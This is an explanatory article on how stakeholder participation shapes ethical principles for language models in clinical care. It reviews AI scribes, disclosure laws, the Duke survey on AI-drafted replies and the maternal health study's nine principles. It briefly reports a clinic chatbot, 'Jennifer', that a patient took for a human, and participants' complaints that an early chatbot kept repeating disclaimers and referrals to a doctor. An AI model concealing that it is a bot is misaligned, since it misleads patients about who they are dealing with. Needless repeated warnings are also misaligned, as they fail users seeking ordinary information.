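# How Stakeholder Participation Shapes Ethical Principles for Language Models in Clinical Care

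## Language models in clinics, ethical principles and participatory design

A large language model (LLM) is a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce or analyse language. Hospitals and clinics use LLMs to write medical notes, answer patients' messages and summarise records. Some of the questions this raises are ethical, such as whether a patient should know that software drafted a message. Hospitals, researchers and companies have begun to ask stakeholders about these questions. Stakeholders are people who use a tool, are affected by it or make decisions about it, including patients, carers, clinicians, researchers and administrators. One US study in maternal health drew nine ethical principles from such conversations, and elsewhere patient panels and citizens' juries have produced recommendations. This work takes the idea of guiding principles from biomedical ethics and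 ways of involving people from participatory design.

### What the models do

One common use is the AI scribe, also called ambient AI. The software records the conversation between patient and clinician and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician checks. By June 2025, 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals using records software from Epic, the country's largest supplier, had adopted a scribe or were installing one, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), a study from Emory University. The time saved looks modest so far. Mass General Brigham, in *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, reported about 16 fewer minutes of documentation a day across five US hospitals, a drop of 10%.

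Models also draft replies to messages that patients send through a portal, the secure website or app where they read their records. A clinician edits the draft and sends it. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 19% of US physicians had AI-drafted replies in their practice and 28% had summaries of patients' charts. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%. The survey covers all kinds of AI, but these are typical LLM tasks. Use has probably grown since the survey closed in early February. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in November that more than half of physicians now use AI daily, based on a survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors.

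Patients also deal with the models directly. Some clinics run chatbots that handle refills and appointments, and many people ask a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% of US adults used one for health information at least monthly in May 2026, up from 17% two years earlier. In *Generative AI as Third Agent* (Campos, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025), the patient advocate Hugo Campos describes giving several chatbots his father's records and photographs of a rash when a dermatology appointment was months away. He checked their suggestions with medical professionals and had the rash mostly under control before the appointment. The same article reports a less happy case, in which a patient who had exchanged friendly messages with "Jennifer" at her clinic asked to say hello to her on arriving and learned that Jennifer was a chatbot.

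### Four principles and an open question

An ethical guiding principle is a general statement of what people should do or avoid, meant to steer many particular decisions. The best-known set in medicine comes from the American bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* in 1979. They named four:

- Respect for autonomy: let patients make their own informed decisions about their care.
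- Beneficence: do good, and weigh the benefits of an action against its harms.
- Non-maleficence: do not inflict harm.
- Justice: treat people fairly, including in who receives care and who carries the risks.

None of the four principles is absolute, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Bioethics* explain, they have no fixed order of rank. Clinicians often put autonomy first when the principles conflict, according to Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, but the theory does not require this. As *Compassionate Principlism* explains, Beauchamp and Childress offer two procedures instead of a ranking, balancing and specification. Balancing is used to decide a particular case. For example, a physician who has promised to take her son to the library, but whose patient needs her to stay late, considers how urgent each is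 and whether a colleague could step in. Specification turns a general norm into a more specific policy. Both require judgement, and two careful people can balance or specify differently.

If a hospital uses a language model to draft replies to patients, respect for autonomy seems to imply that it should tell them. One account of this principle, in *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists*, explicitly includes respectful treatment in disclosing information. Whether beneficence and non-maleficence also support disclosure depends on how it affects patients, and there is some evidence about this.

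Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. Each member read up to three invented exchanges: a refill request, a question about a side effect, and a scan that might show cancer. Either physicians or GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, had written the reply. The researchers labelled each reply as human-written or AI-written, sometimes deliberately falsely, or left it unlabelled. On a five-point satisfaction scale, the model's replies scored 0.30 points higher than the physicians'. But replies labelled as AI-written scored 0.13 points lower than those labelled as human-written, regardless of who had written them.

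Patients slightly preferred the model's text but were slightly less satisfied when told that AI had written it. A hospital that cared only about satisfaction would therefore use the model without telling patients. Cavalier and colleagues considered this option, disclosure, and letting each patient choose whether to be told, which they thought ethically reasonable but hard to implement. They favoured disclosure, arguing that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from and that concealment would deepen an imbalance of power that already favours clinicians. Disclosure also reduced satisfaction only slightly, with 78% of ratings favourable under the AI label and 82% under the human one. These figures date from late 2023 and a model that is now several generations old, and patients may have grown used to AI since, but the conflict between the principles does not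 depend on the exact figures.

A hospital that decides to disclose its use of AI must also decide how much to tell patients and which messages need a notice. A bare notice may tell patients little, while a full account of the technology, its risks and its benefits may overwhelm them, a worry Cavalier and colleagues take from the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby. Lawmakers in two US states have made different choices about which messages need a notice. The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires a clinic that uses generative AI for messages about a patient's health to add a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. The requirement does not cover messages about scheduling or billing, or those a licensed provider has read and reviewed, so a clinic can send an AI draft that a doctor has approved without mentioning AI.

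The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 2026, has no exemption for reviewed text, though both legislatures could claim to respect autonomy. Providers must make a disclosure whenever they use AI in relation to a patient's care, normally by the date of the first service. They must tell the patient that they are "interacting with" an AI system, and the Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* describes the duty in the same terms. It is unclear whether a patient who receives an AI draft edited by a doctor is interacting with AI.

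Physicians do not seem to regard disclosure to patients as pressing. The American Medical Association asked them to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear rules on liability came first, and rules on disclosure to patients came last. If the answer depends on how people weigh one good against another, it matters a great deal which people are asked.

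### Where participatory design comes from

In participatory design, or co-design, the people who will use a technology or be affected by it help design it. The method grew out of labour politics in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s. Employers were bringing in computers to plan and monitor production, and unions feared that their members would lose skills, control of their work or their jobs. In Norway, the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Iron and Metal Workers' Union so that members could study the planned systems and formulate demands. Unions and employers then reached agreements that gave workers a right to information about new systems and a say in their introduction. Researchers in Sweden and Denmark ran similar projects. In the 1980s, the UTOPIA project designed tools with newspaper typographers, who tried out mock-ups of equipment that did not yet exist.

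These researchers assumed that workers and managers had different interests, and they openly took the workers' side. The workers also had a union that could bargain for them. Patients seldom have anything comparable, and much of the participation described in later sections takes place without that bargaining power.

Health research developed the same idea separately. Pillai (2023), in *Toward Community-Based Natural Language Processing (CBNLP)*, traces it to two South African physicians who moved to a rural region in the 1940s and trained local residents as health workers. Community-based participatory research grew from such work. Community members help define the problem and work with researchers throughout the study. Both sides should benefit, and the partnership is meant to outlast the project. Patient involvement is a looser term for including patients in research or in running services.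 For example, the US Department of Veterans Affairs has panels of veterans who advise researchers, and some institutions appoint patient partners, who are patients or carers with a continuing and usually paid role.

Pillai complains that little of this had reached natural language processing (NLP), the field of computer methods for handling human language, which includes LLMs. Developers consulted clinicians, but mostly to label data. Patients may know things that clinicians do not. For example, people who speak a dialect can tell what a post written in it means, and whether the writer is joking or in distress. Patients may also want different things from a tool than researchers do. They might prefer fewer false alarms, while researchers might prefer a model that misses few cases. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for LLMs in *Stakeholder-centric participation in large language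 models enhanced health systems*, and argue for participation at every stage of development.

How much participation is enough? Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizens' involvement in urban renewal, gave the classic answer in her 1969 article "A Ladder of Citizen Participation". Her ladder has eight rungs, in three groups:

| Group | Rungs, from the bottom up | What participants can do |
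|---|---|---|
| Non-participation | Manipulation, therapy | Lend their names, or receive instruction and "treatment" from officials |
| Tokenism | Informing, consultation, placation | Hear and be heard, with no assurance that anything will change |
| Citizen power | Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Negotiate, hold a majority of the votes, or run the programme |

Arnstein judged participation by how much power people had over the outcome. Pillai uses a scale with five levels: inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. At the lowest level, developers explain to a community where their data come from. At the highest, community members vote on which data and models to use and make decisions about deployment. The two lowest levels have almost the same names as two of Arnstein's rungs, but Pillai treats them as legitimate ways to take part, while Arnstein considered them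 tokenism. The disagreement continues, and critics accuse several health AI projects of token participation.

### Six steps from participants to rules

The cases in this field differ in size and method, but all go through six steps: organisers choose participants, inform them, gather their views, combine those views, turn them into principles or decisions, and give the result authority. A project can rank high on Arnstein's ladder of participation at one step and low at the next. The Duke survey, a modest consultation, shows at which steps decisions are made.

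Organisers, and often funders, choose whom to invite. Duke invited 2,511 unpaid volunteers from its standing committee. Invitees can decline, which also affects who takes part. Those who responded were older, more educated and more often white than those who did not.

Whoever writes the briefing then decides what participants know. Pillai recommends plain-language tutorials, written with community members, which might explain NLP through email autocomplete. The Duke volunteers received only a short exchange and perhaps a label. That suits an experiment on first reactions, but it would be poor preparation for a policy debate.

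Participants have the most freedom when they give their views, though someone else usually picks the questions. An open interview, unlike a rating scale, lets a patient bring up a worry that no researcher foresaw. The Duke team never directly asked its volunteers whether they wanted to know about AI. It inferred their preference from their satisfaction scores, but a person can dislike a piece of news and still want to hear it.

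Combining participants' views involves judgment as well as technique. Researchers may average ratings, as at Duke, but an average can hide a minority with strong objections. For interviews, they often use thematic analysis, in which they label passages and group the labels into broader themes. The analyst decides which remarks belong together and what to call them. A vote or a negotiated consensus leaves more of these decisions to the participants but takes more of their time.

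Someone must then turn what participants said into recommendations for an institution. At Duke, the research team did this and recommended disclosure, even though disclosure had lowered satisfaction. Its ethical reasons were good, but they did not come from the survey. The volunteers had more say over the wording. In a follow-up survey, 893 of them ranked five possible notices, all drafted by clinicians and patient-experience staff. The favourite, ranked first by 33%, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". That wording gives Dr. T. too much credit if the model wrote the text and the doctor only approved it, and a patient drafting the notice might have put it differently.

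Institutional leaders or lawmakers take the last step. Cavalier and colleagues reported that their health system was introducing the notice the volunteers had ranked highest, so the ranking affected practice. Legislatures can go further. In Texas, the attorney general can seek up to $200,000 for a violation that the provider cannot correct. Clinicians also want a role in this step. In the American Medical Association's survey, 55% of physicians wanted to be consulted about AI in their practice, and another 30% wanted to be responsible for introducing it. Consultation and responsibility are different rungs of Arnstein's ladder, and a hospital that consults physicians does not thereby give them responsibility.

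## The maternal health study: who took part and what they valued

Antoniak, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *NLP for Maternal Healthcare*, asked three groups of people in the United States how clinicians and developers should use language models and other NLP tools in maternal care. The five researchers came from the Allen Institute for AI, three universities, and the Center for Health Justice at the Association of American Medical Colleges, which represents US medical schools and teaching hospitals. They collected the answers in 2023 and drew nine guiding principles from them. The groups were small, and one had just spent hours learning about bias in NLP.

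### Why maternal health

The researchers gave three reasons for choosing maternal health. Others had already applied NLP to it many times, for example to predict high-risk pregnancies from medical records. Childbirth is also common, and is often a person's only major contact with the health system, so many people have views about it. Finally, Antoniak and colleagues call maternal health a "perfect storm" of vulnerabilities, with a history of bias and of unequal power between patients and clinicians. Black women in the US are about three times as likely as white women to die in childbirth. A 2005 estimate found that 46% of maternal deaths among Black women and 33% among white women were preventable.

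The team had another reason to ask patients because researchers in the earlier studies it reviewed had analysed mothers' words without asking them what they wanted from the analysis. Many of these studies were attempts to monitor or predict mothers' psychological states, such as postpartum depression, and most used social media posts or medical records.

The researchers hope the principles from the maternal health study will transfer to other areas of health care, but people may want different things from a chatbot that discusses inducing labour than from one that discusses a broken wrist.

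### The three groups

The first group attended a public online workshop on NLP and maternal health. The team recruited the other two through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. One was made up of current or former healthcare professionals, and the other of people who had given birth in the previous five years, whom the paper calls birthing people.

| | Workshop participants (39) | Healthcare workers (30) | Birthing people (30) |
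|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Mailing list, social media, word of mouth | Prolific, about $15 an hour | Prolific, about $15 an hour |
| Work | 38% community non-profits, 27% public health research, 24% state or local public health, 8% doulas | 20% nurses, 17% pharmacy, 10% physicians; 33% had worked in maternal care | 20% had worked in health care, 7% in maternal care |
| Race and ethnicity | 41% Black, 41% white, 16% Hispanic, 5% South Asian | 57% white, 23% Black, 7% East Asian, 7% Southeast Asian | 73% white, 20% Hispanic, 17% Black |
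| Education | 38% master's degree, 30% PhD | 50% bachelor's degree, 17% master's degree | 33% bachelor's degree, 30% high school |

(The table leaves out smaller categories, and participants could choose more than one.)

The paper's abstract gives the number of workshop participants as 39, but its study diagram gives 236. The AAMC Center for Health Justice's *Methods* (2023) explains that 236 people took part in the session and 39 of them answered the survey. So only about one in six workshop participants chose any values, and they may have been the most committed ones. The same page reports 53 survey responses from people who had recently given birth, while the paper reports 30. Neither document explains the difference.

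Another oddity is that three of the birthing group's 30 members gave their age as 65 to 74, which is hard to reconcile with a birth in the previous five years. Either they entered the wrong age or they did not belong in the group. Because they make up a tenth of the group, the error matters more than it would in a large survey.

### Lectures, a chatbot and a discussion

The Maternal Health Equity Workshop included talks that the people on Prolific did not hear. Geisel School of Medicine's *Register now for the Maternal Health Equity Workshop* (2023) advertised it as a five-hour online event on 18 May 2023. Maria Antoniak, the study's lead author, gave the introductory talk on NLP, according to the AAMC Center for Health Justice's *Maternal Health Equity Workshop Resources*. Other speakers presented research, including a study of what people discuss online in each trimester of pregnancy. Ruha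 Benjamin, a professor of African American studies at Princeton, led a session on bias and racism in NLP.

All three groups then tried a chatbot. The team had built a simple interface around GPT-3.5, with privacy warnings, advice to consult a health professional, and example questions. GPT-4 was available, but GPT-3.5 was cheaper and could more easily serve a hundred or more people at once. For many participants, this was their first direct contact with a modern language model.

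Workshop participants also drew on their work or their own lives to describe situations in which someone might turn to the chatbot. In one, a first-time mother has pelvic pain that keeps her awake. Earlier providers ignored her, so she hesitates to tell her new one and asks the chatbot whether the pain is normal. Another participant wrote as a Middle Eastern patient who wanted to know how to make a dismissive doctor take her seriously. In the slides *Natural Language Processing for Maternal Healthcare*, Antoniak counts the themes in the questions the team collected. Interpreting symptoms came up 38 times, inequity 15 times and dismissal by clinicians 14 times. Many of the writers were professionals imagining a patient, so the questions are useful examples of what a maternal health chatbot might have to deal with but don't show what patients usually ask.

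Next came the discussion. The organisers divided the workshop into eight online rooms for 30 minutes, each with a moderator, who was either one of the researchers or a trained volunteer. The researchers analysed recordings from four of the rooms and written comments from five. Participants discussed four sets of questions:

- How was your experience with the chatbot?
- What are your dream NLP tools for maternal health, and what should nobody ever build?
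- Who would benefit from such tools, and who would be hurt?
- What principles should guide their use?

The Prolific participants answered the same questions alone, in writing. They could not respond to one another, so a nurse never heard a birthing person disagree with her. The advantage of writing was that no one steered them or talked over them.

The final survey asked about trust, experience with AI, sources of health information and ethical values. It also asked birthing people whether they would want their provider to use AI and to tell them about it. The paper does not report their answers, which would have been valuable even from 30 people because the Duke survey had left out the question of telling patients.

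### What the old model affects

The age of GPT-3.5 matters most for participants' opinions of the chatbot itself. An earlier version of the paper, *Designing Guiding Principles for NLP for Healthcare* (Antoniak, Naik and colleagues, 2023), lists their complaints. The chatbot did not name its sources, and it kept repeating that it was a language model and that the user should see a doctor. Some participants wanted answers that suited the reader's literacy and culture. Others noticed that slightly rewording a question could produce a very different answer.

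Some of these complaints are now out of date. Many current chatbots can search the web and link to the pages they use, and they are much better at rewriting an answer for a particular reader. Researchers now test them on the points that participants raised. *Trust, Safety, and Accuracy* (2026) put 17 pregnancy questions, some about myths common in India, to ChatGPT-4o, Perplexity and Gemini, and measured how readable the answers were. It found ChatGPT and Perplexity especially promising for countering myths, though newer versions have since been released.

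The study's timing also matters for interpreting participants' enthusiasm. Most of those who compared the chatbot with a search engine preferred the chatbot, but chatbots were new to many of them. People who have since used one for months, and perhaps caught it in a mistake, might be more or less impressed. Participants' choice of values depends less on the model, because the survey asked about NLP systems for maternal health in general. Still, someone who had only used GPT-3.5 briefly may have worried more about performance than a user would today.

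### Where the twelve values came from

The survey took its list of values from *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022). Those researchers started from a review of published AI ethics guidelines and added performance because developers often use it to compare models. They then tested their explanations of the values on members of the public. "Non-maleficence" and "beneficence", two of the four classic principles of medical ethics, confused people, so the researchers replaced them with "safety" and "social good". They dropped "trust" because it was too general and overlapped with other values.

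Antoniak and colleagues used the same definitions, with "NLP system" in place of "AI system" in most of them. In shortened form:

| Value | What a system or its developers should do |
|---|---|
| Safety | Work reliably, and anticipate and reduce physical, emotional and psychological harm |
| Privacy | Collect as little sensitive data as possible, give notice and ask for consent |
| Performance | Produce useful, accurate results with little delay |
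| Accountability | Make clear who is responsible and liable, and allow appeals |
| Transparency | Let people see why and how the system reached a decision |
| Fairness | Treat people equally and avoid reinforcing stereotypes |
| Human autonomy | Give people choices and preserve their control over their lives |
| Inclusiveness | Consider people who might otherwise be left out or marginalised |
| Dignity | Uphold each person's worth and human rights |
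| Social good | Support well-being, peace and economic opportunity |
| Solidarity | Share benefits and burdens, and leave no one behind |
| Sustainability | Limit electricity use and waste |

Each participant chose five values from a fixed list, which makes groups easy to compare but limits what they can say. The definitions draw on documents from Microsoft, Google, IBM and the European Union, among others, so participants chose from options that institutions had largely written. Some values overlap. For example, a model that gives wrong medical answers fails on both safety and performance. The list omits human connection, which several participants mentioned in the discussions, though the survey did include an optional question about missing values.

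Jakesch and colleagues had surveyed three groups of their own about the list. After removing participants who failed attention checks, they had 516 people from a sample matched to the US census, 607 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) and 140 AI practitioners. In the census-matched sample, 76% put safety among their five most important values, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. The crowdworkers mostly agreed, though they chose accountability less often. The practitioners chose safety and performance less often than the census-matched sample did, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often.

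The researchers estimated that political views accounted for about 27% of the difference between practitioners and the public on fairness. Liberals gave fairness more weight, and 52% of practitioners described themselves as liberal, compared with 26% of the public. People who reported having experienced discrimination were more likely to put fairness ahead of privacy, but they did not rate fairness as more important overall.

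The 2022 study also asked people what developers should do when two values conflict. All three groups put safety ahead of autonomy. The public was almost evenly split between fairness and performance, but respondents favoured fairness for a bank's loan system and performance for a clinic's diagnostic system. Antoniak and colleagues did not ask about conflicts, so their survey can show that many people care about autonomy, but not whether those people would accept a less safe tool to have more of it.

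### What each group chose

Birthing people and healthcare workers chose safety, privacy and performance more often than workshop participants did, while workshop participants were more likely to choose inclusiveness. Birthing people and workshop participants chose human autonomy more often than healthcare workers did. Healthcare workers more often chose transparency and accountability.

The second division may reflect the two groups' different concerns. The survey's definition of accountability includes liability, and clinicians have obvious reasons to care who is liable when software makes a mistake. Physicians in the American Medical Association's survey also ranked liability rules first. Patients are more likely to worry about losing control of a decision. This explanation is plausible, but the healthcare group included only three physicians and six nurses, and nobody asked them why they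 chose as they did.

Agreement on autonomy may also hide differences. The paper reports that birthing people who chose autonomy often chose social good as well, while workshop participants paired autonomy most often with performance and seldom with inclusiveness. With so few people, though, a handful of different answers could change these pairings.

### How much 30 people can show

Suppose that 15 of 30 birthing people choose autonomy. If they were a random sample, the 95% margin of error would be:

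1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.18

The margin of error is 18 percentage points either way, so the true share could plausibly be between 32% and 68%. For the 39 workshop participants, the margin is about 16 points.

A comparison between two groups carries the uncertainty of both. With 30 people in each group, their percentages must differ by about 25 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If 50% of birthing people and 30% of healthcare workers chose autonomy (invented figures), the 20-point gap could still be due to chance. Comparing three pairs of groups on twelve values also requires 36 comparisons, and about two of them would appear statistically significant at the 95% level by chance even if the groups were identical.

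Antoniak and colleagues describe the differences between groups in words and show them in a bar chart, but they report no significance tests. The bars show each value's share of a group's choices, not the share of people who chose it. Each person chose five of the twelve values, so on average 42% of people chose each value, although the chart's scale stops at 17.5%. A bar at 10% means that about half the group chose that value, and a difference of about five points between two groups' bars means a gap of 25 percentage points in the share of people who chose it.

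The survey alone does not firmly establish any of the differences. The preference of the two Prolific groups for safety, privacy and performance is the most believable result, because Jakesch and colleagues found the same three values near the top in a sample of the public 17 times as large as either group. Combining the Prolific groups also helps a little, because a comparison of 60 people with 39 requires a gap of only about 20 points. The contrast over autonomy, transparency and accountability has no such support and depends on 30 healthcare workers, so it is best treated as a hypothesis.

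Antoniak and colleagues found no large differences in values between people with more and less trust in others, in healthcare providers or in AI. But splitting 30 participants in half leaves about 15 per group, and a difference would need to be roughly 36 points to be distinguishable from chance. The study could easily have missed smaller effects of trust.

All these margins assume random samples. None of the groups was one, so the real uncertainty is larger.

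### Why the workshop may have differed

Antoniak and colleagues name three likely reasons for the differences between groups but say they cannot separate the three. One is that the groups have different interests. Someone at a community non-profit works with people whom the health system has served badly, and might choose inclusiveness for that reason alone.

The lectures may also have influenced the workshop participants' answers. Before seeing the survey, participants had heard hours of talks on NLP and its biases. The definition of inclusiveness, which mentioned people who might be marginalised, closely matched what they had just heard. They also held less positive views of AI than the Prolific groups, which may be another effect of the talks, though they had less experience with AI to begin with.

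The third reason is self-selection. The event had "maternal health equity" in its title, and the AAMC Center for Health Justice's *Maternal Health Equity Workshop* describes "anti-racist, anti-discriminatory, and pro-equity considerations" as part of the programme. People who gave up much of a working day to attend probably already cared about inclusion, whereas the Prolific participants came for a paid task.

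Political leaning might be a fourth explanation. Like the 2022 AI practitioners, the workshop participants chose inclusiveness more often and safety and performance less often, and political leaning explained some of the practitioners' choices. Antoniak and colleagues did not ask the workshop participants about their politics, so this explanation can't be tested.

The team could have isolated the effect of the lectures by, for example, giving half the workshop the survey before the talks and the other half the same survey afterward. The lectures had some value, because people who have never heard of bias in NLP cannot give a considered opinion about it. But only the workshop group received them, so the study compares informed volunteers with uninformed paid respondents, and the two groups differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show what the lectures changed.

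### Who was missing

All the Prolific participants lived in the US, and the birthing people spoke English. The study would not have reached patients who need an interpreter, who might have strong views for or against a chatbot. Some participants had given birth during the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have affected their experience of care.

Few participants were Asian. The team tried to recruit more East, South and Southeast Asian people who had recently given birth, but found very few on Prolific. The latest Listening to Mothers survey, which is about maternity care and not AI, used other means to include extra Asian and Indigenous respondents, according to the National Partnership for Women & Families' *About the Survey*.

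The healthcare group has a more basic weakness. Anyone who had ever worked in a healthcare profession could join, and only a third, about ten people, had worked in maternal care. The rest could speak about clinical work in general, but had no experience of a labour ward. The survey therefore included few clinicians who look after pregnant patients and would have to use these tools or work alongside them.

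## The nine principles of the maternal health study

Knowing that many people value safety does little to help a developer. To develop guidance, Antoniak and colleagues relied mainly on what participants had said and written, and on their own knowledge of NLP and maternal health. The balance between these sources varies considerably from one principle to the next.

### From remarks to principles

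The team analysed recorded discussions, written comments, free-text survey answers and the questions that participants had typed into the chatbot. It began with open coding, the labelling step of thematic analysis. Slides by Antoniak show labels of this kind, with 34 chatbot questions about labour, 21 about pain, 13 about race, 13 about the care team and eight in which someone was planning what to say to a clinician. In one of those eight, a patient whose provider wants to induce labour at 39 weeks asks the chatbot how to tell the provider that she wants to wait until 41 weeks for labour to start.

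The researchers then grouped the labels into themes, a step called axial coding. They discussed the themes, revised them several times and settled on three themes and nine principles. They also drew on the survey results and on earlier writing, including ethics guidelines for machine learning in health care and *Data Feminism*, a book by Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein about power in data science. They say the practical advice under each principle comes from their experience as NLP researchers and healthcare workers.

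This method is common in qualitative research, but readers cannot trace the principles back to participants' remarks. Antoniak and colleagues do not report how many participants raised each theme, which labels they merged or where they disagreed with one another. They had asked participants directly what principles should guide NLP in maternal health, and a list of the answers would have been useful.

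Participants did not vote on the principles, and the paper describes no stage at which they saw, ranked or approved a draft. The AAMC Center for Health Justice said on its workshop page that attendees would supply information, which the Center would analyse over the summer to produce the principles. Its agenda set aside 85 minutes for the whole exercise, which left attendees little time to draft anything. The team could still have sent them the list afterwards. Duke did something similar when it asked its volunteers to rank possible notices about AI.

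### The doula and the principle about power

A doula gives non-medical support before, during and after a birth. One healthcare worker in the study wrote that "an AI chatbot can eliminate the need for a Doula". The worker seems to have meant this as a benefit, because Antoniak and colleagues contrast the remark with one from a birthing person who saw the same prospect as a harm. The birthing person wrote that nurses and doulas might see fewer people seeking care if mothers relied too heavily on AI.

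Both remarks are about work that a tool might take away from someone, and the researchers used them to make a point about power. They noted that male obstetricians replaced midwives in the early 20th century, with good and bad consequences for patients, and cited D'Ignazio and Klein's argument that power should be a central concern of data science. Midwives and doulas already have a precarious position in the care team, which a new tool could easily weaken further. The resulting principle is "Be aware of power dynamics in the care team".

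The study therefore recommends that developers learn the history, work out who will use a tool and whom it might replace, and consider building something that helps the care team work together instead of a chatbot that takes over one member's job. They should also ask whose language is in the training data, who receives the predictions, who controls the tool, and whether it concentrates power in a single role. A hospital following this advice might talk to its midwives and to local doulas before signing a contract.

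The doula remark probably didn't produce the principle. Antoniak and colleagues' 2023 preprint already had the principle under the same name, with the same warning about midwives and doulas, but illustrated it with a different remark, that AI "should not be used instead of actual and necessary medical care". The doula remark replaced that one in the published version. It may have been among the coded passages all along, but the quotations in the paper are illustrations and do not show how the researchers reached their conclusions.

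Other signs suggest that the idea of power came largely from the researchers. Their source for the history of the care team is an article by Ruha Benjamin, who also spoke at the workshop. Antoniak had co-written a 2019 study of how people negotiate power in birth stories. This background doesn't make the principle wrong, and someone who knew nothing of the history might have filed the doula remark under "jobs" and missed its importance. But the researchers were interpreting when they saw a hierarchy in two participants' worry or hope that a chatbot would replace people.

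The preprint included a recommendation that NLP practitioners reflect on their own position in the hierarchy and on who makes the decisions, but the conference paper omits it. The recommendation remains in the version for practitioners by Antoniak, Naik and colleagues, which appears in *About the Foundations*, a page on the AAMC Center's website. There, the principle covers power in "the care and research teams".

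### The full list

The table gives the principles in the conference paper's wording, each with a few words from a participant and one practical consequence.

| Theme | Principle | A participant's words | What a hospital or developer might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Be aware of power dynamics in the care team | "an AI chatbot can eliminate the need for a Doula" | Find out whose work a tool would take over before buying it |
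| Context | Know the politics and implications of your measurements | Insurers could "cut corners, have more profit" | Decide what the data are for before collecting them |
| Context | Learn from maternal health traditions and communities | "diminishing all the work that's been done in the past" | Work with midwives, community groups and other disciplines |
| Measurements | Optimize for outcomes that support the whole person | "It's about the whole experience" | Follow users over a long period and ask how the birth went for them |
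| Measurements | Protect all groups of birthing people | Whatever can benefit people "also has the potential to hurt" | Test a chatbot with different vocabularies, accents and languages |
| Measurements | Hold onto the human: empathy, emotion, relationships, complexity | "Human connection is important and should be emphasized" | Let patients and clinicians adapt a tool to their needs |
| Values | Include the voices of those seeking care | "there needs to be community input" | Run surveys and user studies throughout development |
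| Values | Always center the agency and autonomy of the birthing person | "knows what kind of information or advice it can and cannot give" | Tell patients when AI assists a clinical decision, and ask for consent where possible |
| Values | Respect and support your data sources | "don't really note their references of where they're getting the information from" | Credit sources and store only the data the tool needs |

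### Context

The warning about measurement is based on the downsides of collecting data. Another study of a well-known problem can use up resources that might have gone towards solving it. Reproductive health is also a political issue, so people may use the data to support an agenda the researchers never intended. And if studies only measure what is wrong in a community, readers may start to blame the community, a pattern for which Antoniak and colleagues cite *Data Feminism*.

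Participants raised the worry about insurers, and one healthcare worker wanted AI that provides solutions to problems instead of "simply acknowledging them". The researchers present this wish as resistance to the surveillance of mothers that they had found in earlier NLP studies, which is a generous reading. Their most serious warning is that a prediction could incriminate a patient in some places. Participants don't mention prosecution in their remarks under this principle, but the warning is good because the US Supreme Court had ended the constitutional right to abortion less than a year before the workshop.

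The principle on traditions and communities draws more on what participants said. One person at the workshop objected to the assumption that AI has to replace older ways of caring for mothers. People have passed on knowledge about birth for thousands of years, and online groups now do some of this too, so a developer who ignores these sources may repeat old mistakes. The principle also includes a healthcare worker's demand that AI should "do no harm". This is non-maleficence, which would fit better under a principle about safety, but the study doesn't have one.

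The recommendation to support storytelling reflects Antoniak's own field of research. It is also difficult to carry out, because birth stories on the internet contain misinformation as well as experience, and a developer who filters out the misinformation may lose some of the experience. Antoniak and colleagues tell developers to weigh the two but offer no method.

### Measurements

Most NLP research on maternal health predicts something easy to define, such as postpartum depression. A patient may care just as much about whether the birth was a good experience or whether she could breastfeed without stress. The workshop participant who spoke of "the whole experience" made almost the same point, so the principle has a clear source in the discussions. Another quotation, from a birthing person who thought it would be great if AI could "tell everything from conception to birth", fits less well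 because it sounds like a request for one tool that covers everything. Antoniak and colleagues immediately add that they do not mean a single model should do every task.

The principle about protecting all groups rests mainly on published research. Clinicians sometimes discount women's descriptions of pain, racial bias contributes to maternal deaths, and a model can copy the biases in its training data or make them worse. Developers should compare treatment as well as outcomes, since two patients with the same complaint may receive different care. Identical care can also be unfair if the patients' circumstances differ. Participants repeatedly raised race and inequity in the chatbot questions, and one person at the workshop wanted tools that would improve clinicians' "race-consciousness". The technical advice comes from the researchers, who warn, for example, against testing for bias simply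 by swapping "she" for "he" in a text, because gender affects much more of a patient's record than the pronouns.

"Hold onto the human" has the most support from participants. People at the workshop described compassion, wisdom and experience as part of care, and a birthing person doubted that women would ever replace medical care with AI advice. The recommended actions are for researchers to learn from outliers instead of deleting them, combine models with interviews and let users tailor a tool. These are good research habits, but they do little for a patient who wants a human being at her bedside. The preprint more directly recommended designing tools to give the care team more time for empathy, conversation and building trust. The AAMC page keeps most of that recommendation, but the conference paper leaves it out.

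### Values

The researchers assumed from the start that developers should include the people seeking care. They chose participatory design before consulting any participants, and they took the slogan "nothing about us without us" from disability activists. The one supporting quotation comes from the workshop group. Participants no doubt agreed with this principle, but it almost certainly did not come from them. The researchers also warn developers not to use consultation as "an ethical veneer" on an exploitative tool.

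Agency is the only principle whose quotations all come from birthing people. Maternal care has a history of disregarding patients' decisions, and Antoniak and colleagues ask developers not to start by doubting patients' ability to decide for themselves, even when studying misinformation. The researchers also want clinicians to disclose when AI makes or assists clinical decisions. In support, they quote a participant who wanted "the person using it" to know what advice it can give. That person is presumably a patient using a chatbot, whose position differs from that of a patient whose doctor uses AI. The birthing group's unreported survey answers about disclosure would have been better evidence.

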